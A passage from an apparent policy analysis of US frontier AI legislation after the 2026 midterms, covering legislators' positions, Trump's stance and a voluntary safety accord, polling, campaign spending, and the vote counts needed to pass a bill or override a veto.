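Hawley is the lead Republican on all three bipartisan bills, so they are weak evidence of broad Republican support. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner for the AI LEAD Act in January.

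The group also overlaps with others. Chuck Grassley, a more traditional Republican than Hawley, is the lead sponsor of the bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Senators could support that bill without accepting Hawley's view that developers should face more lawsuits.

### Supporters of a ban

Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Ro Khanna think nobody should build superintelligence. Sanders told the Senate in the first week of December that AI development should count as a national emergency, according to AP. Abdul El-Sayed, who will join the Senate in January, wants a ban too.

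Three of these four are Democrats, and Sanders is an independent who caucuses with them. AP notes that some Republicans have helped introduce proposals to slow AI development, but that is a much weaker commitment than banning superintelligence. Sponsors of the kill switch bill, for example, want the government to be able to stop an AI system but would still let companies build it.

### One national standard, or authority for the states

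Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson are among the Republicans who fear that regulation will slow American companies. Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. Some of them still want to address catastrophic risk. Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar first introduced an AI accountability bill in 2023, and their recent talks with Cruz started from that bill.

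Some Democrats have shared the concern about burdensome rules. Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047, and so did eight California members of Congress in a letter to Governor Newsom.

Other conservatives object to Congress overriding the states at all. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026, the Washington Examiner reported. A year earlier, he had voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, another example of how a vote on a large package may not reflect a legislator's view of one of its clauses. Roy gave up his House seat to run for Texas attorney general, so he won't be in the next Congress.

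Thomas Massie of Kentucky was one of two Republicans who voted against that budget bill. He objected mainly that it would add to the federal debt, so his vote is poor evidence of his views on AI, although it fits his general preference for a smaller federal government.

Conservatives like Roy and Democrats who want strict state laws can together block a federal ceiling, which would stop states from setting stricter rules. They would find it harder to pass a law together, because many of the Democrats would add federal rules as a floor that states could exceed, while a conservative who wants less power in Washington may oppose those rules too.

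### Who has moved

Cruz has changed his position on whether Congress should act. In 2025 he wanted to restrain the states without putting comparable rules on developers, but by September 2026 he was negotiating a possible duty of care for developers. His position on preempting state laws has changed less, and the draft under negotiation reportedly included preemption.

Khanna's position has changed more. He was one of the eight members who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it would hurt small businesses and innovation. He now cosponsors a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The two positions could be consistent, because a ban aimed at a few giant projects could spare small companies, but he now accepts far more federal control over AI than SB 1047 would have given California.

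### Trump's position

On 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slower development, President Trump mocked the idea. WLRN reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

Later that month, he signed a voluntary safety accord with six executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP notes that the accord leaves open future regulation.

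The accord could help either side in Congress. Opponents of a law can argue that the companies have already agreed to audits. Supporters can answer that companies that accept an outside auditor voluntarily will struggle to call a legal requirement unworkable. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no fine, while skipping an Illinois audit could bring a $1 million penalty.

Congress has not sent Trump a frontier AI bill, so he has not had to decide whether to veto one. His statements and the White House's opposition to Utah's mild HB 286 suggest that he would veto a strict bill. But his administration set up voluntary testing and forced Anthropic to suspend models, so it does not object to every use of government power over developers. He might accept a bill that gave his officials discretion and overrode state laws.

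Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats could try to align their bills with the White House's March framework. He mentioned its goals of protecting children, containing electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI. None of these goals is about catastrophic risk, so Democrats could not present frontier rules as something Trump had already asked for, though they could offer him some of the goals in exchange for such rules.

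### What the polls measure

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". An Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, which Hendrix cites, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Republican figure suggests that a Republican legislator could vote for some regulation without defying most of the party's voters.

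These answers don't show which regulation people want. Someone who thinks the government has done too little may be worried about deepfakes, job losses or chatbots that harm children. The exit polls are also ambiguous. Crowell & Moring cites one in which 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many of that 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills, water or noise.

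The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate sponsored SB 1047, commissioned a poll in which 77% of Californians surveyed favored requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned another poll, in which respondents were told that SB 1047 would create a new regulatory agency and might make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, so each poll largely measured how they reacted to the description they were given.

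### Campaign money

AI companies and investors have funded political committees on both sides. Leading the Future, a network that favors light national rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards.

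Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress. A committee in the network ran advertising that attacked him over work his former employer, the software company Palantir, did for immigration enforcement. Voters would have learned little about AI safety from such advertising, so the result of a race can't show whether they approved of a candidate's position on it.

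Political spending may affect legislators more than voters. A member of Congress who expects $2 million of hostile advertising after sponsoring a bill may decide not to sponsor it, and no roll call would record that decision. Donors on the other side can reduce this fear by promising to help members who support safeguards.

Advocacy groups are also spending outside elections. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. AP reports that it is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

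### The November results

Democrats won the House and the Senate amid anger over the cost of living and the war with Iran. They had 259 House seats in late November (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). A recount in Minnesota gave them another on 3 December, by just over 300 votes out of more than 320,000 (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). Republicans have 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December because no candidate won a majority (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Republicans are the favorites in both.

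Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will succeed Pelosi in the House after defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). His victory shows that a politician can regulate AI companies and still win in the city where several of them have their headquarters, but it doesn't show that his AI bills won him votes. Both candidates were Democrats, and Wiener's victory statement listed AI alongside housing, health care, transit and several other causes.

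Wiener wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections, which would put him close to Trahan's revised bill. Another newcomer, William Lawrence of Michigan, called for a pause on AI development but centered his campaign on opposition to local data centers.

The election results may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and full control of six state governments. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. New attorneys general can investigate AI companies under existing consumer protection laws without waiting for a frontier AI law.

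In Congress, Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become speaker, and his party's first priorities are health care and the cost of living. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

### The votes a bill would need

The following numbers assume that every member votes, every Democrat supports the bill, and Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs. The 56 Senate Democrats include independents who caucus with them.

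| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House Democrats could pass a bill without Republican votes even if 42 of their members voted against it. In the Senate, Democrats need one more Republican vote to end debate for each Democrat who votes to continue it.

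Democrats look able to win four Republican votes, since Hawley, Grassley, Cruz and Thune will all still be senators and each has sponsored or negotiated a bill on the dangers of AI. But they have supported different bills. Hawley wants more lawsuits and government testing, while Cruz and Thune are more worried about slowing the industry. Democrats would have to find a text that all four accepted, or make up for any who refused by winning over senators who have not yet shown much interest.

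Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take votes from a quarter of the Senate's 44 Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans, or roughly 30. The FRONTIER Act has only 12 sponsors, some of them Democrats, so its known Republican supporters are far too few.

Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the annual defense bill, which members considered essential, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Frontier AI rules attached to a defense bill would be harder to veto than the same rules alone. But the rules would first have to survive negotiations over the bill, in which Republican leaders could demand their removal.

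A deal with Trump would avoid the need to override a veto, but he would probably want federal law to replace state frontier AI laws. The bill could still pass the House if up to 42 Democrats opposed it over that condition. If 10 of the 56 Senate Democrats opposed it, supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate, more than the 11 needed to override a veto if Democrats stayed united.
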